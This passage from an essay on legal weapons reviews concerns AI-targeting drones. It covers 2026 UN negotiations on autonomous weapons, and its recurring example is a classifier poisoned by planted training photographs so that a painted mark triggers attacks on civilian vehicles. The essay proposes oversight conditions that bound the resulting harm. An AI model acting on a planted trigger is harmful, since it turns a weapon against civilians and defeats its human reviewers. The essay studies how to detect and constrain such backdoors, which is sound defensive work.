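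Reviews of cyber weapons may be a better model than reviews of missiles, because a cyber weapon is also software that changes often. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* describes several tools that reviewers of AI could borrow. One is a standard framework for recording a program's design features and its technical and performance characteristics. Another is a toolkit of past incidents and hypothetical scenarios. The experiment with the yellow square on the stop sign would fit well there, because a lawyer who had read about it would be more likely to ask about marks on roofs. Military laboratories for AI could resemble cyber ranges, the closed networks on which soldiers practice attack and defense.

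These tools would support the assumption that experts can inspect the system, and the habit of repeating cyber reviews after significant changes would help with updates. But the two kinds of weapon are only partly alike, because engineers can explain a cyber weapon's code to the lawyer line by line, which they can't do with a classifier's weights. The post also acknowledges that realistic simulation is particularly difficult for both.

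It also says that cyber devices that cause harm after someone performs an innocuous act might count as booby traps, which have their own restrictive rules. This could matter for planted triggers. Painting a dairy's logo on a van is an innocuous act, so a lawyer might argue that whoever planted the trigger had turned the drone into a booby trap for the dairy's drivers. The argument would be stronger against the saboteur than against the drone's owner, who doesn't know the trigger is there.

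### The UN expert group's text

The December 2025 draft by the UN group working under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) had some useful provisions for reviewers. Under the draft, states should carry out legal reviews, and should review later modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects or attacks targets. They should also test weapons, including in realistic simulations, and make sure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters through learning in the field. If states did all this, it would be safer to assume that the system stays the same and that the tests represent its use.

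The draft did not mention backdoors or tampering. It called for states to prevent "unintended bias", including in data sets. The labeling firm's employee introduces bias deliberately by adding photographs, but a check for unintended bias could still uncover it.

In the group's final session, from August 31 to September 4, 2026, delegates argued over most of the wording about testing. The UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of one meeting, shows Australia asking to restore the word "realistic", which a newer draft had dropped, before "simulations". Britain wanted simulations only "when necessary", arguing that other evidence might be enough. It also wanted states to review modifications with a "material" effect, a standard it said reviewers already know.

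The dispute most relevant to the drone was about the word "traceable". Mexico and Peru wanted the text to mention traceability. The British delegate explained that engineers use the term to mean being able to reconstruct an AI system's life cycle, the origins of its data and the logic behind its outputs, and suggested referring only to explainability. That would remove the term more useful for the drone, because an engineer could find the poisoned photographs by tracing the origins of the data, while nobody can yet fully explain why the classifier labels a vehicle "military".

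According to a UN transcript from September 4, Türkiye said it understood that nothing in the report requires anyone to share source code or training data. A ministry can still demand both in a contract, but it could not cite the report in support. Türkiye also listed the paragraph on legal reviews among those that by then used "must", and said it took the word to refer only to duties each state already had. Since Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, it was accepting very little. Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, had asked in *Box IV* (2026) for the whole report to become legally binding.

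American and Russian diplomats weakened the text in the last hours of negotiation by removing a requirement that AI weapons operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner, according to a Washington Post investigation summarized in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026). A Xinhua report on the same investigation, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), adds that they removed a requirement for people to review AI-identified targets before an attack. Each country had brought roughly ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes. The deletions deprived reviewers of two of the most useful phrases in the text, since a drone that attacks buses with triangles is neither predictable nor reliable.

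The group adopted its report by consensus on September 4. The UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records a later meeting at which the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, called the agreed text a "monumental result" and said it still required that people be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged the text incomplete but good enough to start negotiating a treaty.

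The report's description of an autonomous weapon as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" could widen the scope of weapons reviews. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari points out that in a network of sensors and weapons, this combination can change from one attack to the next. If a drone takes its pictures from a roadside camera on Monday and from another aircraft on Tuesday, a lawyer who reviewed the drone with its own camera has not reviewed either combination. Sari thinks the camera itself might then need an Article 36 review, though it is unclear whether the diplomats intended this.

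The CCW's parties then held a review conference in Geneva in November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". Early on November 21, the conference agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with no settled content or legal status, and dropped the words "prohibitions and restrictions" from the text. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) likewise attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition. Because the process requires consensus, either country can block binding rules, so a state that wants its reviewers to search for hidden triggers will have to require this itself.

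### Approval with conditions

A reviewer who cannot certify that the drone has no hidden behavior can still limit the damage such a behavior could do. The average number of civilian vehicles that the army's drones attack in a day because of a trigger is at most

V × t × q × (1 − h)

V is the number of civilian vehicles the drones examine that day, and h is the chance that a person stops the attack. As before, t is the share of vehicles that carry the trigger and q is the chance that it works.

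Nobody can measure t or q for an undiscovered trigger, but neither can exceed 1. If both were 1, every vehicle would carry the mark and the mark would always work. The average therefore cannot exceed V × (1 − h), whatever the trigger is. The reviewer can lower this limit by reducing V or increasing h, without learning anything about the classifier. The number of missiles sets a separate limit.

The table applies this to 200 drones with two missiles each. The vehicle counts are invented, and the rows with human control assume that a person stops 95 percent of attacks on civilian vehicles.

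| Condition | Civilian vehicles examined per day | Most that could be attacked because of a trigger | Harm that remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, over a town | 2,000 | 400, when the missiles run out | An enemy paints buses anywhere in the town |
| Defensive use only, at a base | 20 | 20 | An attack on delivery vans or refugees near the base |
| Stable setting, a closed desert road | 5 | 5 | An enemy paints one of the few vehicles allowed in |
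| Direct human control, over a town | 2,000 | 100 on average | A person trusts the label or cannot see the vehicle clearly |
| Defensive use with human control | 20 | 1 on average | The same mistake, near the base |

These are worst cases. In ordinary traffic the real number might be zero for years, but an enemy who knows the trigger can choose t.

A defensive-use condition lets drones fire only at vehicles that approach a base, so an enemy can't get buses in the next town attacked by painting them. The condition should state a distance, because a commander could describe almost any strike as defensive. It works best where civilians have no reason to come close, such as around a ship far out at sea. It works much worse for a base in a city, where food deliveries arrive every morning and frightened families may run toward the soldiers for protection.

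Defensive weapons have killed many civilians without any backdoor. Human control did not prevent such deaths in July 1988, when the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter jet about to attack and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. A limit on the number of vehicles does not limit the number of people inside them, so a reviewer concerned about school buses should also count passengers.

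Tests can represent actual use when the setting is stable, such as a closed desert road. If only the same 300 vehicles are allowed on the road, testers can photograph each one from several angles and show the classifier all of them. They would discover that it labels the dairy's van "military", even if they hadn't thought to test for triangles, because the van is on the list. This would catch most accidental triggers. An enemy could still paint a vehicle after the tests, so guards would have to check for new markings at the entrance, or the army would have to repeat the tests whenever a vehicle's appearance changed.

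The condition holds only while the setting stays the same. If fighting closes the main highway, hundreds of families may take the desert road instead, in vehicles that are not on the list. The approval should therefore state what ends it, such as more than ten unlisted vehicles in a day, and someone has to count the vehicles.

**Direct human control** is the only condition in the table that would protect the bus in the town. A person who sees a clear picture of a school bus will recognize it with or without a triangle, because the trigger works on the classifier and not on people. Testers can therefore measure h without knowing the trigger. They can label pictures of civilian vehicles "military" and mix them into operators' routine training without warning. If the operators reject 300 of these in a row, the testers can be 95 percent confident that such operators approve fewer than 1 percent,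 at least for pictures of similar quality.

Real operators may do worse, because a tired person who has approved hundreds of correct labels may stop looking closely. The UN draft asked states to reduce this habit, known as automation bias. Showing operators the classifier's label only after they have judged the picture themselves may help. This takes a few more seconds per target and doesn't help if a picture taken from 2,000 meters is too unclear to judge, so the reviewer could also forbid attacks on anything an operator cannot identify unaided.

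Some states object to constant human control on principle. In a UN transcript of the expert group's talks, one delegation said it contradicted the idea of autonomy and was impossible to put into practice. The objection is fair for defense against a swarm of incoming missiles, because a person who had to approve every shot would be too slow. It is weaker for a drone that hunts trucks, because a person would usually have time to approve a strike before the truck got away.

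These conditions do little about the colonel who paints triangles on villagers' cars. If he both decides where the drones fly and approves the targets, h is zero for his attacks. The reviewer could require a second person outside his command to approve each target, or at least have the drone store every picture so investigators could see what he saw.

Conditions also make the drone much less useful, because the army bought it to find tanks among civilian traffic and the safest conditions keep it away from that traffic. Commanders will ask for exceptions, much as they did with the 1 percent rule for cluster munitions, and a limit written only in a manual is easy to ignore in an emergency. The army can build the limits on area, time and missiles into the limiter, so that a commander who wants to fly over the town has to get an engineer to change the code. If the drone also checks its software's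 hash before each flight, it will stay on the ground until someone approves the new version.
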